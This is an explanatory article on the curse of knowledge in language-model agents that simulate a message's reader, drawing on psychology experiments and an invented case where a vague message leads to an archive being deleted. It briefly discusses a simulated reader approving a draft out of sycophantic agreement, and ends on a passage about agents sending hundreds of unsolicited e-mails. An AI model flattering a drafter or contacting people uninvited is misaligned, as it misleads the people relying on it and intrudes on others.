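# Curse of knowledge when a language model simulates the readers of its own message

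## How a model tries out a message on a simulated reader

The curse of knowledge is the trouble well-informed people have in predicting how less informed people will judge or understand something. Camerer, Loewenstein and Weber introduced the phrase in *The Curse of Knowledge in Economic Settings* (1989) to describe people who could not set aside their private information when they guessed what others had predicted without it. In a footnote, they credit Robin Hogarth with suggesting the term.

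A similar error can arise when a language model, the kind of program behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude, tries out a message before sending it. The model writes a draft, then plays the recipient and predicts their reaction. If the model can still see everything it used to write the draft, it may interpret the message as intended when the real recipient would interpret it differently.

### Weights, context and agents

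Given a passage, a language model predicts the next token (a word or piece of a word), then the next, until it has written an answer. *How context affects Claude's performance and cost*, a tutorial from Anthropic, the company that makes Claude, explains that the model draws on its training and its context. Training adjusts an enormous set of numbers, called weights, until the model predicts text well. In the process, the weights also come to store facts and habits of phrasing. The context is the text the model has available when it answers: its instructions, the conversation so far, the files it has opened and the reasoning it has already written. Anthropic's leading models can take up to a million tokens of context, which the tutorial compares to three copies of *Moby-Dick*.

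A model's weights usually stay fixed once it is in use, as *Defining AI Models and AI Systems* (2026) notes, and every session runs on the same weights. Each session has its own context. Two sessions of the same model therefore share general knowledge and turns of phrase, but nothing that happened in one reaches the other unless somebody carries it over. Song (2026), in *Cross-Context Review*, stresses that a new session has no memory of an earlier one, however recent. Many products carry information over by having the model write notes in one session and inserting them at the start of the next. When a conversation grows too long for the context, a summary replaces it.

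Anthropic's *Effective context engineering for AI agents* defines agents as "LLMs [large language models] autonomously using tools in a loop". The model writes a command, a surrounding program runs it and adds the result to the context, and the model writes the next command. This can go on for hours and fill the context with file names, test results and small decisions that no person has read. The agent then has to tell somebody what happened.

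### From draft to decision

The drafter is whoever writes the message, here usually an agent. The recipient is the real person who receives it and has only their own background to interpret it with. A simulated reader is a language model that plays the recipient and reports how the message will come across. The intended reading is what the drafter meant the recipient to understand.

The agent drafts a message and gives it to a simulated reader, which responds. If the response fits the intended meaning, the agent sends the message. If it doesn't, the agent rewrites the message and tries again, or asks a question before sending it. The same procedure works for actions. Before deleting a file, for example, an agent can simulate how the file's owner would react. Simulated readers are appealing because they cost only a few cents to use, and a real reader can read a message for the first time only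 once.

*Improving Interpersonal Communication by Simulating Audiences with Language Models* (Liu, Yen and colleagues, 2023) describes an early version. The system starts from a situation and a goal, such as a chief executive who has thirty seconds on television to sell a new phone. A model first produces pieces of advice, some deliberately unorthodox, and then writes three candidate messages for each combination of advice. Next it lists the audiences that matter, writes a profile of each, and plays each in turn. Each simulated audience compares the candidates in pairs, and a candidate scores one point for a win and half a point for a tie. The system weights each audience by its importance and gives the user the candidate with the highest total. *Cognitive Models and AI Algorithms Provide Templates for Designing Language Agents* (2026) presents this sequence as a reusable design for agents.

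In the phone example, the model that plays the media has to choose the presentation it would give more coverage to. Its choice shows which message it prefers, but not what it took either message to mean. How the audience understands a message may hardly matter in advertising, but it is the most important thing to know if somebody will act on the message.

### The old exports

Take an invented case. An agent has spent hours moving a company's customer database to a new server. That morning it exported a few tables as test copies, to rehearse the move. The move has worked, the copies take up space, and the agent writes to the head of the support team, who can clear files from the shared drive:

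> The old exports are safe to delete now.

This sentence is clear within the session because the agent has made only one set of exports, has called them "the old exports" since the rehearsal ended, and has nothing else in its context that fits the name. Before sending the message, the agent asks itself how the support lead will read it. The simulated reader, which has access to the whole session, answers: "The lead will understand that this morning's test copies can be deleted. The message is short and clear. It needs no changes."

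The support lead has never heard of the test copies but does know the yearly archive, a folder of exported customer records with one subfolder for each year back to 2017. These are old exports, and the agent in charge of the database has just said that they are safe to delete, so the lead deletes them.

Nobody in this story was careless in any ordinary sense. The agent even checked whether the phrase was clear, but it based the check on the same text that had made the phrase seem clear.

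Agents often write messages of roughly this kind. In *Measuring and Reducing Unusable Replies of LLM Agents*, Jiang, Tan and colleagues (2026) examined 480 replies that eight current models sent to a scripted requester while carrying out research and business projects. They separated what the requester had seen (their own messages, their own files, the agent's earlier replies) from the agent's private context, which covers everything else the agent produced or received during the work. By their measure, 54% of the replies failed because the requester could not interpret them, they did not answer the request, or they were in the wrong language. Among the failed replies, 46% referred to material the requester had never seen, and 42% used a label the agent had coined during the work. One reply cited "R07", an identifier the agent had used when looking up a paper. Replies after three or more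 rounds of tool use failed 70% of the time, compared with 48% for replies that followed no tool use.

These figures come from a model that judged the replies from the requester's position. It agreed with the majority of five human annotators on 82% of a test set of 300 replies, so the overall pattern is probably right even if individual judgments are unreliable. However, the annotators were researchers standing in for the requester. No drafter in the study had to predict how a reader would respond, so the study shows how often there is something for a simulated reader to catch, but not how often one would catch it.

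Reminding the drafter about its reader, which seems simpler than running a simulation, did very little here. When Jiang and colleagues told the agents that the user had seen only their own messages and the agent's earlier replies, the failure rate went from 52% to 50%, a change too small to distinguish from chance. Giving the agents a list of what the reply had to contain, with a definition of every unfamiliar name, lowered the rate to 43%.

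The support lead's misreading is also harder to catch than the problem with "R07". A reader who doesn't know what "R07" means will get stuck and ask, but the support lead has no reason to ask about "the old exports", because the lead wrongly takes the phrase to mean the yearly archive. The judging model in this study lists the questions a requester would need answered, looks for a passage that answers each one, and counts any unanswered question as a gap. If the model had the lead's background, it could accept the yearly archive as the answer to "which exports?", find no gap there, and pass the message.

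A simulated reader therefore has to state what it takes the message to mean and what it would do next, in enough detail for somebody to compare the answer with the intended reading. Approving the message or looking for holes in it is not enough. The answer "I will delete the old exports" is useless for this purpose, because the agent will read its own meaning into the phrase. A more specific answer, such as "I will delete the folders for 2017 to 2025", immediately shows the agent that the reader has misunderstood.

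### Three ways to run the simulation

The agent can run the simulation in its own session, as it did above, which takes one extra question and no setup. A similar option is a fork, a copy of the session that does a side task. In Claude Code, Anthropic's programming agent, a fork inherits the entire conversation so far, according to Anthropic's *Create custom subagents*. *Organizing Context in a Multi-Agent Harness* (Bengre and Curme, 2026) describes the same option in a tool from LangChain, a company that makes software for building agents, and notes that forking can be faster and cheaper than starting afresh because the fork doesn't have to gather the same information again. Inheriting that information is a problem when simulating a reader, because a fork that plays the support lead already has the test copies in its context.

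Some evidence suggests that telling the model to disregard what the lead hasn't seen is unreliable. In *Self-Blinding and Counterfactual Self-Simulation Mitigate Biases and Sycophancy in Large Language Models*, Christian and Mazor (2026) gave models a scenario that mentioned a person's race and gender. They then gave the models a version without those details in the same conversation and told them to imagine that they had never seen the original. The models still did not answer as if the details had been absent. Judging a person is fairly different from guessing how a colleague will read a sentence, but the instruction is of the same kind. *The Curse of Knowledge in Role-Playing Language Models* (2026) reports a similar failure in models that play fictional characters.

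The agent can also open a new session and brief it with a summary of the work and the reasons for the message. People often do this to each other, as in "I'm telling the support lead that this morning's test copies can go; does this read all right?" The question gives away the meaning that a fresh reader was supposed to find in the message, so the answer will probably be that it reads fine. The audience profiles of Liu and colleagues are close to this, because the model writes them from the speaker's own account of the situation and the goal.

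An agent is also likely to get a briefed session unless somebody plans otherwise. An ordinary helper session in Claude Code (a "subagent") does not see the main agent's conversation or the files it has read, but it does receive a task message from the main agent and the project's standing notes. Anthropic offers no setting that stops those notes from loading for a custom subagent. If the agent wrote "old exports = test copies from this morning" into the project notes after the rehearsal, the helper will receive that note too. This is a realistic worry, because 23% of the coined labels that Jiang and colleagues traced first appeared in notes that the agent had written in an earlier session. A helper also starts in the same working directory and, unless somebody restricts it, with the same tools as the main agent, so it could open the folder and find the test copies.

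The remaining option, context isolation, is to simulate the reader in a new session that holds only the message and the recipient's background. For the support lead, the instructions might read, "You head the support team at this company. You know that the database is moving to a new server this week. Your team keeps a yearly archive of exported customer records on the shared drive. The following message has just arrived from the agent in charge of the move. Which files does it concern, and what do you do?" Nothing in this session mentions the test copies, so the model answers that the message concerns the yearly archive and that it would delete the folders, perhaps after asking why the company no longer needs them. This answer doesn't match the intended meaning, so the agent rewrites the message: "You can delete the test copies that I made this morning, in the folder migration-test. Please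 keep the yearly archive."

The judging model of Jiang and colleagues works on this principle. It has knowledge of the requester's field and access to what the requester has read, but not to the agent's work. Bengre and Curme give similar advice for agents that check other agents' work, because a checker that inherits the first agent's reasoning may anchor on it, but they report no measurements. Isolating a model from the agent's work isn't enough to make it simulate the recipient, however. Song compared reviews from the full session, from a new session with the original request and the finished text, and from a new session with the text alone. The reviewers had to consider whether a reader could misinterpret something, but the text-only reviewer wasn't told who that reader was or what they already knew. Such a reviewer could flag "the old exports" as vague but couldn't tell the agent about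 the archive.

The agent usually has to write the recipient's background itself, and it may know little about the support team. If it has never heard of the yearly archive, it can't include the archive in the instructions, and the simulated reader will probably reply that it doesn't know which exports the message means. That reply misses the real danger but is still enough reason to hold the message. The agent can also put too much into the background, which is harder to notice. To be thorough, it might add "the lead does not know about this morning's test copies" to the lead's background, which tells the simulated reader about the test copies. A new session also uses the same weights, so a mistake that comes from the model's own habits can persist there.

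## How people misjudge what readers will take from their words

People make the agent's mistake too, and psychologists have been measuring it since about 1990. In some experiments, a writer or speaker predicts how well an audience will understand, and the experimenters compare the prediction with what the audience understood. In others, a bystander learns what the writer meant and predicts how someone who doesn't know this will interpret the message. The bystander's task is the closest human parallel to a simulated reader that can see the drafter's whole session.

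### Senders who overestimate their own clarity

For a doctoral dissertation at Stanford in 1990, Elizabeth Newton had people tap out the rhythm of well-known songs while a listener tried to name each one. The tappers expected listeners to name about half the songs, but the listeners named only three out of 120. The tappers had the tune in their heads as they tapped, and apparently found it very hard to imagine the taps without it.

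Tapping is an unusually bad way to convey a song, so we shouldn't expect such a large gap in ordinary messages. In one of the five experiments in *Egocentrism over e-mail* (Kruger, Epley and colleagues, 2005), students sent each other short statements, some serious and some sarcastic, by e-mail or as a voice recording. Senders expected recipients to recognise the tone nearly four times in five with either medium. Recipients did so about three quarters of the time with recordings, but only a little over half the time with e-mails, where guessing would have been right half the time. Recipients believed they had judged about nine in ten correctly, so, like the support lead, they had no reason to ask.

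The last two experiments tested why senders get this wrong. If a sender "hears" the intended tone while rereading the e-mail, changing what the sender hears should change the prediction. In Study 4, senders read their statements aloud before sending them, in a tone that either fitted the intended meaning or clashed with it. Those who used the clashing tone were less overconfident. In Study 5, senders who had first watched a video of somebody performing a joke were more likely to overestimate how funny the recipient would find it in writing, according to the British Psychological Society's summary. The text of the e-mail was the same either way, and only the sender's experience, which the recipient didn't share, was different.

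These studies are about tone, but the support lead misread what a phrase referred to. A 2002 study by Keysar and Henly is closer to that case. Speakers read out sentences with two possible meanings (in one, either Angela or a man could have had the gun) and tried to get the intended meaning across. They thought listeners had understood 72% of the sentences, but listeners had understood only 61%. The University of Chicago Chronicle notes that the speakers knew beforehand that the sentences were ambiguous. They still thought their intonation had made the meaning clear.

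Knowing the listener well makes people more confident without making them much more accurate. In *The closeness-communication bias*, Savitsky, Keysar and colleagues (2010) seated two couples in a circle, facing away from each other. One person at a time spoke ten ambiguous phrases, each with four possible meanings, to the other three. "What have you been up to?" could express annoyance that somebody was late, ordinary interest, suspicion of an affair, or a playful guess about a surprise party. The speaker then estimated how many phrases each listener had understood.

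Sixty students took part with a close friend or partner, and 24 married couples took part in a second version. Friends, spouses and strangers all beat the 2.5 correct answers that guessing would give. The students' friends did slightly better than strangers, though the difference could have been chance. The spouses, who had been married for 14 years on average, did no better than strangers. Yet speakers expected their friend or spouse to do much better. Listening spouses made the same mistake and were more confident that they had understood their partner than that they had understood a stranger. Neither speakers' nor listeners' confidence was related to how well they had actually communicated.

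### Bystanders who know what the writer meant

A simulated reader playing the support lead has no stake in believing that the message was clear, as its sender does, so experiments with bystanders are more useful here. They began with *The illusory transparency of intention* (Keysar, 1994), in which participants read stories like this one. Mark asks his office mate June to recommend a restaurant and takes his parents there. The next morning he leaves June a note: "You wanted to know about the restaurant, well, marvelous, just marvelous." In one version the food was poor and the service mediocre, so participants know that Mark is being sarcastic. In the other the dinner was good and he means it. Participants had to decide whether June would take the note as sarcastic.

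June wasn't at the meal and has only the note, so the quality of the food can't affect how she reads the note. Yet readers who knew that the meal had been bad were more likely to expect her to notice the sarcasm. Keysar (1998), in *Language users as problem solvers*, reports the same difference whether Mark spoke to June or wrote to her, which rules out the idea that readers were imagining a sarcastic tone of voice that June would hear.

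The same chapter describes an older study of children by David Olson that resembles the case of the old exports even more closely. In the study, Lucy has two pairs of red shoes, one old and one new. She wants Linus to bring the new pair, but she asks only for her "red shoes". Children between five and eight who knew which pair Lucy wanted tended to think her words identified it. Keysar argues that adults have the same tendency and have merely learned to correct for it.

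A Dutch replication shows roughly how much people correct for their own knowledge. In *The Curse of Knowing*, Damen, van der Wijst and colleagues (2018) gave 229 employees of a financial company the restaurant story and one other, this time with e-mails as the messages. The employees rated each message from 1 (very sincere) to 7 (very sarcastic). Their own readings averaged 5.3 when they knew that things had gone badly and 1.8 when they knew that things had gone well, a gap of about 3.6 points. Their predictions of the recipient's reading averaged 3.1 and 2.1, a gap of about one point when it should have been zero.

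The employees therefore discounted most, but not all, of what they knew. Even after a bad meal, their average prediction was on the sincere side of the scale. An adviser like this would probably get the clear cases right and do the most harm where a message could easily be read either way.

None of these experiments included a real June. Keysar argued, surely correctly, that her reading of the note couldn't depend on the food, but nobody measured how actual recipients read it. The experiments can therefore show that private knowledge changes a prediction, but not how far the prediction is from a real reader's interpretation.

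### The objection that the stories are odd

Gerrig, Ohaeri and Brennan (2000), in *Illusory transparency revisited*, replicated Keysar's result with the original stories but disputed what it meant. They wrote new versions that left out how the event had gone. People who read these were just as likely to judge the remark sarcastic as people who knew the event had gone badly. Perhaps "marvelous, just marvelous" sounds sarcastic on its own, in which case knowing about the bad meal added nothing.

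This is a good objection, and it means that tests of a simulated reader need to compare it with a reader who knows nothing beyond the message. June is in that position, since she has only the note to go on.

But the objection doesn't show that the informed readers set aside what they knew about the food. If they had, they would have made the same prediction after a good meal as after a bad one, and they didn't. If the bad meal didn't raise their predictions, the good meal presumably lowered them, and June knew no more about a good meal than about a bad one. Keysar had already written in 1998 that the evidence was the difference between the two versions, regardless of how high the predictions were in either.

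Gerrig and colleagues also thought it was strange for Mark to leave a sarcastic note for somebody who couldn't tell that it was sarcastic. People generally assume that the characters in a story are cooperative and sensible, so they may conclude that June must have some way of knowing. When the stories gave a character a reason to hide the true meaning, readers used their private knowledge appropriately. Gerrig and colleagues concluded that people are only trying to make sense of an odd story, and that private knowledge doesn't mislead them.

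Keysar called the criticism unfounded and defended the design in a 2000 reply, *The Illusory Transparency of Intention*, which shares its main title with the 1994 paper. The critics answered in *What can we conclude from speakers behaving badly?* (2000) that judgments had varied greatly from one experiment to the next. They blamed demand characteristics, cues that suggest to participants what answer the experimenter wants.

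The result of one of Keysar's follow-ups fits both his explanation and that of Gerrig and colleagues. In this version, Mark hated the restaurant but wrote "marvelous" to spare June's feelings. Readers knew about the bad meal but no longer expected June to detect sarcasm. Keysar took this to mean that people project the meaning a writer intends, rather than any fact they happen to know. Gerrig and colleagues would predict the same result, because a sensible person telling a white lie would make it convincing.

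Later experiments by Celia Klin and Kristin Weingartner count somewhat against the critics. In 2005 they measured reading times instead of asking for judgments, so it is hard to attribute the results to a wish to please the experimenter. Readers who knew that the restaurant visit had gone badly slowed down at a sentence saying that June thought it had gone well. Klin and Weingartner (2009), in *Who Knows What?*, found the effect even when somebody other than the intended recipient read the message. Even a considerate writer has no duty to make a note clear to someone who happens to pick it up, so it is hard to explain this result by an expectation that writers will make themselves clear to their addressees.

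Both explanations predict errors when a model simulates a reader. The model might read "the old exports" in light of the test copies and treat that reading as obvious, or it might infer that an agent would write "the old exports" only to somebody who knew which ones it meant. In both cases, the support lead deletes the archive.

### How large the effect is

The best evidence on the size of the effect comes from a simpler task, in which nobody has to interpret a message. Susan Birch and Paul Bloom described it in their 2007 paper *The Curse of Knowledge in Reasoning About False Beliefs*. A girl called Vicki puts her violin in a blue box and leaves. Her sister moves the violin to another box and rearranges the boxes. Adults then estimate how likely Vicki is to look first in each one. The obvious answer is the blue box, and people who didn't know where the violin had gone gave it a probability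 of about 70%. People who knew it was in the red box, which now stood where the blue one had been, gave the blue box only about 60%. Knowing where the violin was had no such effect when it was in a box that Vicki had no particular reason to try.

In *Do Adults Show a Curse of Knowledge in False-Belief Reasoning?* (2014), Rachel Ryskin and Sarah Brown-Schmidt repeated the task in seven experiments with large samples and estimated the true effect at less than half of the original size. Anyone who cites the 2007 result alone is therefore overstating the effect.

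The effect may be larger for messages. Vicki's case can be solved with the rule that people look for things where they left them, but no comparable rule gives June's reading of a note or the support lead's reading of "the old exports". The predictor has to work out what the words suggest to someone with a different background, which gives private knowledge more room to interfere. The bank employees' gap of one point on a seven-point scale is probably a better guide for messages than the violin or tapping results, though it comes from only two stories. The gap was 1.4 points among employees with less education and 0.8 among those with more.

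### Reminders and feedback

Reminding the bank employees whose view they were supposed to take did not narrow the gap in their predictions. Before the stories, half of them did a warm-up in which they read about the recipient's love of mountains and animals and then made choices on her behalf, such as skydiving or a visit to a brewery. Their gap was 1.0 points, compared with 0.9 for employees who did not do the warm-up.

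Choosing outings for somebody is a weak reminder of what that person doesn't know. A second experiment in Damen, van der Wijst and colleagues (2020), *Can the curse of knowing be lifted?*, used a more direct one. Before each prediction, people had to say what the recipient knew about the event, and the experimenters corrected anybody who credited the recipient with too much. This didn't reduce the bias either. Jiang and colleagues' agents also hardly improved when reminded of what their users had seen, though that reminder was much less pointed.

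Damen, van Amelsvoort and colleagues (2021), in *Lifting the curse of knowing*, tried feedback instead. Their 142 Dutch students read twelve stories about a man called Tom and heard the voicemail he left at the end of each. In one, he tells his friend Eileen after a dance class that he can't think of better ways to spend his Tuesday evenings. The student knows whether the class was fun or whether the instructor spent it on attendance lists and forms. After predicting how Eileen would take the message, some students were told how accurate they had been, on a scale from completely right to completely wrong. Others read what Eileen did next, in this case that she went to look for her dancing shoes. A control group read something irrelevant, and then all the students predicted again.

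On the second attempt, the control group's ratings still depended on what they knew. On the same 1-to-7 scale, their ratings were 3.8 when Tom was being sarcastic and 3.1 when he was sincere. Students who had learned how accurate they had been gave much lower ratings, but a gap remained, at 1.8 against 1.4. Students who had read about the dancing shoes gave ratings of 1.4 in both cases.

That last result is less impressive than it sounds, because these students had more or less read the answer. A better test is whether the feedback improved students' first predictions on later stories. For the sarcastic messages, students who read about the recipients' reactions averaged 3.9 on their first predictions, not reliably different from the control group's 4.3. Students who learned their accuracy did improve, averaging 2.7. But the right answer was "definitely sincere" in every story, so a student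 could have learned to choose low numbers without thinking about Eileen. Damen and colleagues suspect something similar, since the remaining gap suggests that private knowledge still affected the predictions.

The control group's figures also support part of Gerrig's objection. The experimenters counted 1 as the correct answer, but students who knew that Tom was sincere put the recipient's reading at 3.1. Most of the distance from the "correct" answer therefore did not come from knowing that Tom was sarcastic. Some of it may not have been an error, if the voicemails did sound slightly sarcastic.

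### Why knowing the meaning distorts the prediction

The best-known explanation is that people start from their own reading and adjust it for the other person, but stop too early. Epley, Keysar and two colleagues set it out in *Perspective Taking as Egocentric Anchoring and Adjustment* (2004). Their evidence is mostly about the effort that adjusting takes. People who had to answer quickly expected recipients to detect more sarcasm than people who could take their time did. In another experiment, people tasted two colas and guessed how many of their peers could tell them apart. Those offered money for an accurate guess gave lower numbers, which suggests that they worked harder to set aside their own knowledge of which was which. People also seem to stop at the first answer that looks plausible. When they gave a range for how many recipients would notice the sarcasm, their best guess was near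 the end of the range closest to their own reading.

Savitsky and colleagues observed the adjustment in people's eye movements. Listeners moved objects around a grid on instructions from a friend or a stranger who couldn't see some of the slots. Asked for "the mouse", they had to choose between a computer mouse that both people could see and a toy mouse in a hidden slot. Listeners glanced at the hidden object about equally often with friends (63%) and strangers (65%). With friends, they were slower to look away from it, and they picked it up in 24% of trials, against 15% with strangers. The first impulse was the same, but people corrected it less when they assumed the other person saw things as they did. Other psychologists dispute this sequence and think people can consider both points of view from the start.

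Much of this account depends on limited time and attention, so we can't assume all of it applies to a language model, which doesn't get tired or relax around friends. A model can write out more reasoning before it answers, which might have the same effect as a longer adjustment, but only a test on models would show whether it does.

A second explanation is fluency, the ease with which something comes to mind. People mistake their own ease for a property of the message. Keysar and Bridget Bly taught people idioms that have fallen out of use, such as "the goose hangs high". Some learned the original meaning, that the future looks promising, and others learned that it means the future looks gloomy. Each group came to think that the meaning it had learned made more sense, and that someone new to the phrase would be more likely to guess it. The more they used the idiom, the less sense the opposite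 meaning made to them. In experiments with 359 students, published in 2017, Birch and three colleagues found that familiarity raised people's estimates of what their peers know, even when they lacked the knowledge themselves.

The idioms closely resemble the labels that agents coin during their work. If an agent has written "the old exports" forty times, always to mean the test copies, its context makes that interpretation far more probable than the other, whether or not the model has a feeling of ease. This part of the fluency account could therefore apply to a model, although the human experiments can't establish that it does.

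Keysar doubts that people make this error because they lose track of where their knowledge came from and forget that June never heard about the food. Other researchers had found that readers are good at remembering which character knows what, and in the white-lie story, knowing about the bad meal didn't cause the error. The 2020 experiment by Damen and colleagues supports his doubt, because people kept making the error even when they had just stated what the recipient knew and been corrected if necessary.

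Human forgetting is a poor analogy for how a language model simulates a reader, at least for recent events. The session usually contains a record of who wrote what and which files the recipient received, and the model can consult it. The difficulty would be in using that record, as it was for the people in the experiment. But facts stored in the weights generally come without a record of where the model learned them, so it may have little evidence for judging whether a support lead would know them too.

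A person who has learned what Mark meant can't unlearn it, so the experimenters could only try to help people ignore it, using reminders, time, money and feedback. Someone using a language model can instead start a session that never contained the information. People's failure to ignore what they knew in these experiments is a reason to try this, but it isn't evidence that it works.

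## Why a simulated reader may agree with the writer

A simulated reader may approve "the old exports" because the test copies are in its context, or because the model interprets such phrases differently from a real support lead, even with the same background. A new session removes the test copies but doesn't change how the model interprets the phrase, so we need to separate the two causes to know how much a new session could help.

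### Splitting the error in two

Let m be the message, i the intended reading, K the drafter's context and B the recipient's background. In the running example, m is "The old exports are safe to delete now", and i is that the lead may delete the copies left over from this week's move and nothing else. Any reading that leads to the same deletions counts as i, so the lead doesn't need to know the agent's name for these files.

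An agent that simulates the lead in its own session gets P_model(i | m, K), the probability that the model reaches the intended reading i of the message m given the drafter's context K. The agent needs P_recipient(i | m, B), the probability that a real recipient reaches that reading from their own background B. Both are easiest to think of as frequencies. The first is how many of a hundred simulated leads would understand the message as intended, and the second is how many of a hundred real leads with the same background would.

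The difference between the two splits neatly if we insert a third quantity, P_model(i | m, B), which is what the same model predicts when it has only the recipient's background:

P_model(i | m, K) − P_recipient(i | m, B)
= [P_model(i | m, K) − P_model(i | m, B)] + [P_model(i | m, B) − P_recipient(i | m, B)]

The first bracket is the context error, where only the information given to the model changes. The second is the model error, which remains when the model and the person have the same information.

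In an invented example, 95 of 100 simulated leads with access to the agent's whole session take the message as intended. Of 100 simulated leads with only the lead's background, 70 do, because they know about the move and could guess that the exports were related to it. The other 30 think of the yearly archive, as the isolated reader did earlier. Of 100 real support leads, 50 take the message as intended. The prediction made with the whole session is therefore off by 0.45, of which 0.25 is context error (0.95 − 0.70) and 0.20 is model error (0.70 − 0.50).

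An agent with the rule "send if the probability is above 0.9" would send this message and have an even chance of losing the archive. With an isolated reader, it would estimate 0.70 and hold the message. That estimate is still much too high, but it leads to the right decision. If the threshold were 0.6, the agent would send the message with or without isolation.

A stricter rule doesn't help much either. Suppose the rewritten message, which names the folder and tells the lead to keep the archive, gets a prediction of 0.97 in the agent's session, and 97 of 100 real leads understand it. The predictions for the rewritten message and the dangerous one then differ by 0.02, while the results among real readers differ by 0.47. The agent can't fix this by subtracting a fixed amount from every prediction, because the error is large for the dangerous message and absent for the rewritten one.

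The two parts of the error can also cancel out. If the isolated model simulated readers as warier than real people and predicted 0.30 when the true figure was 0.50, a context error of 0.20 would raise the in-session prediction to 0.50, and isolating the model would make the prediction less accurate.

Researchers can measure context error without human readers by running the same model once with K and once with B, but measuring model error requires real recipients. Keysar's restaurant experiments measured only something like context error, because June was not a real person. *Prospective Interpretation Risk* (Yang, Deen and colleagues, 2026) defines a measure close to what the agent needs, the probability that a particular receiver reconstructs a different task from the one the sender intended, but the receivers it studies are other language models, not people.

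### The argument and its weak points

The argument for expecting context error is that a simulated reader in the drafter's session has information the recipient lacks and doesn't reliably set it aside. The information it fails to set aside makes the intended reading look more likely than it is, and the agent then acts on the resulting prediction. Each of these claims could turn out to be false.

Results from Jiang and colleagues suggest that recipients often lack facts they need to understand a message, at least when they have handed over work and are waiting for a report. The study came close to a direct test, which would take real messages, list the facts that settle what each one means, and check whether the recipient had them. The writer's extra information doesn't always matter. A colleague who has followed the move all day knows about the test copies, and thousands of lines of test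 output have no bearing on what "the old exports" means.

Models may be able to set the information aside. A good enough reasoner could use the session's record of who has seen what to predict correctly how the lead will read the message. In *The Curse of Knowledge in Role-Playing Language Models*, open-weight models (those that anyone can download) often used facts their characters couldn't know, but five of six proprietary models rarely did. This is a serious objection, since many agents run on proprietary models. But a model that avoids stating facts its character couldn't know might still simulate a lead who relies on the test copies to interpret a phrase without ever mentioning them.

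A direct test would compare two sessions that differ only in what the agent means by "the old exports". In one session it means this morning's test copies, and in the other it means last month's backups. The real lead knows about neither, so the simulated lead should give the same answers in both. If its answers change to match the agent's meaning, the model is using information it should have ignored.

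Private information could also make a model underestimate how well readers will understand a message. An agent that has spent the morning sorting out a mix-up over file names might expect every reader to be confused, and a model that has just read a reminder of how little the lead knows might overcorrect. This would lead to needless rewrites, which are annoying but don't cause anything to be deleted. People usually err in the other direction, expecting readers to reach the intended reading. To show the same error in models, a test would have to find that the drafter's context raises predicted understanding of messages that readers actually misunderstand.

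Finally, a bad prediction does no harm if the agent ignores it. In *Current Agents Fail to Leverage World Model as Tool for Foresight*, Qian, Acikgoz and colleagues (2026) let nine models try out actions in a simulator before taking them. Some models used it in fewer than 1% of cases, the models misused about 15% of its predictions, and having it didn't reliably improve their results. In the games, navigation and robot tasks, the simulator was a copy of the actual environment, so inaccurate predictions can't explain this. But none of the tasks involved writing to a reader, and the models, which included GPT-4o and GPT-5, are well behind today's.

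An agent benefits from simulating a reader only if it acts on the simulation's predictions. To test whether it does, a developer could replace some predictions at random with false ones and count how often the next draft changes. A developer can also use a program that blocks any message scoring below 0.9, so that the agent doesn't decide whether to send it.

### Other reasons for a wrong approval

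Some models rate their own writing more highly than other people's, a bias researchers call self-preference. It depends on who wrote the message, so it should disappear if a colleague writes it and the model only plays the reader. Context error would remain, because the test copies would still be in the session.

A model may also approve a message because it was asked a leading question, such as "does this read all right?" The agent can check for this by telling the model that a colleague found the message confusing. A model that was only agreeing will probably then say the message is unclear. If the problem is context error, the model may concede that the message could be clearer, but it will still name the test copies when the agent asks which files the lead would delete.

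The agent's ignorance about the recipient is harder to separate from context error. The old exports may involve both, because the agent may never have come across the yearly archive. Context error and model error can be cleanly separated only if the agent's session also contains everything the lead knows. Otherwise, some of the 0.25 comes from what the agent doesn't know.

To find out how much of the error comes from missing information about the archive, we could add the archive to the agent's session and leave the test copies in. If the prediction fell from 0.95 to 0.75, missing information caused most of the error, and a better description of the lead would have fixed most of it without a new session. If the prediction fell only to 0.92, the model would still be interpreting the phrase as the agent does, despite having the archive. In either case, the curse of knowledge accounts for the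 rest of the drop to 0.70, which happens only when the test copies are removed.

The curse of knowledge may be more than one error. *Cross-Disciplinary Taxonomy and Modeling of Misunderstanding Generation, Amplification, and Detection* (Abbaschian, 2026) sorts misunderstandings into eleven mechanisms and places the curse of knowledge under "Common-Ground Overestimation", in which someone acts as if the other person shared their background. In one example, a doctor handing over a patient mentions "some abdominal discomfort" but not the suspected internal bleeding, assuming the colleague already knows the full situation.

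Abbaschian distinguishes this from "Perspective-Taking Failure", in which people know what the other person can see or know but don't use it. The example comes from an earlier experiment much like the one with the two mice. When asked to move "the tape", meaning a cassette, participants reached for a roll of adhesive tape that the speaker couldn't see.

The agent can distinguish an overestimate of common ground from a failure of perspective-taking by asking its simulated reader whether the lead has heard of the test copies. If the model wrongly answers yes, correcting it may be enough. If it answers no but still predicts that the lead will delete the right files, it isn't using information it already has, so another reminder probably won't help much. Most models in the role-playing study correctly stated what their characters could perceive, and people in Damen and colleagues' study still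 made mistakes after having to state what a recipient knew. The agent's mistake may therefore be closer to a failure of perspective-taking. Abbaschian's categories are a proposal, though. One person classified all nine example cases, and nobody has yet tested whether others would agree.

### Hard cases

If half of all readers would take an ambiguous message one way and half the other, a simulated reader that gives the intended reading a probability of 0.5 is correct. Context error occurs when the drafter's information hides the ambiguity. Abbaschian discusses the 1977 accident at Tenerife, where a departing crew radioed in fog that they were now at takeoff. They meant that they had started their takeoff run, but the controller understood that they were waiting at the takeoff position. The aircraft hit another on the runway, killing 583 people. A simulated controller with the crew's information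 would have known that the plane was moving, and would probably have seen only one sensible reading.

Sarcasm is harder to judge because the wording itself may reveal it, as Gerrig and colleagues argued about Mark's note. A prediction that June will notice the sarcasm could therefore be right even if the predictor knows the meal was bad.

Agents are seldom sarcastic, but they have to turn down requests, and a polite refusal can be misread in much the same way. In one of Abbaschian's invented cases, a manager says "That would be very difficult", meaning no, and a colleague takes it as a request for help with the difficulty. A simulated colleague that has just seen the decision to refuse will easily recognise the refusal. The intended reading therefore has to include what the sender is doing with the words, such as refusing, as well as what the words are about.

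Sometimes the recipient knows more than the writer about the subject of the message. For example, the agent might write to a database administrator who knows that one table was damaged in the move and that this morning's test copy is the only good version. The administrator understands the message and replies, "Don't delete anything!" The simulated reader didn't predict this reply, but the agent's extra knowledge didn't cause this failure, and a new session wouldn't have helped unless someone had told it about the damaged table.

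A recipient can also understand a message and resent it. In December 2025, AI Village, a project that lets agents from several companies pursue open-ended goals in public, told its agents to do random acts of kindness. According to AI Digest's *Do random acts of kindness!* (2025), an act counted only if the recipient confirmed that they appreciated it. The agents sent hundreds of unsolicited thank-you e-mails. On Christmas Day, an agent running on Claude Opus 4.5 wrote to Rob Pike, a co-creator of the Go programming language, to thank him for decades of work and for showing that good solutions often come from removing complexity.

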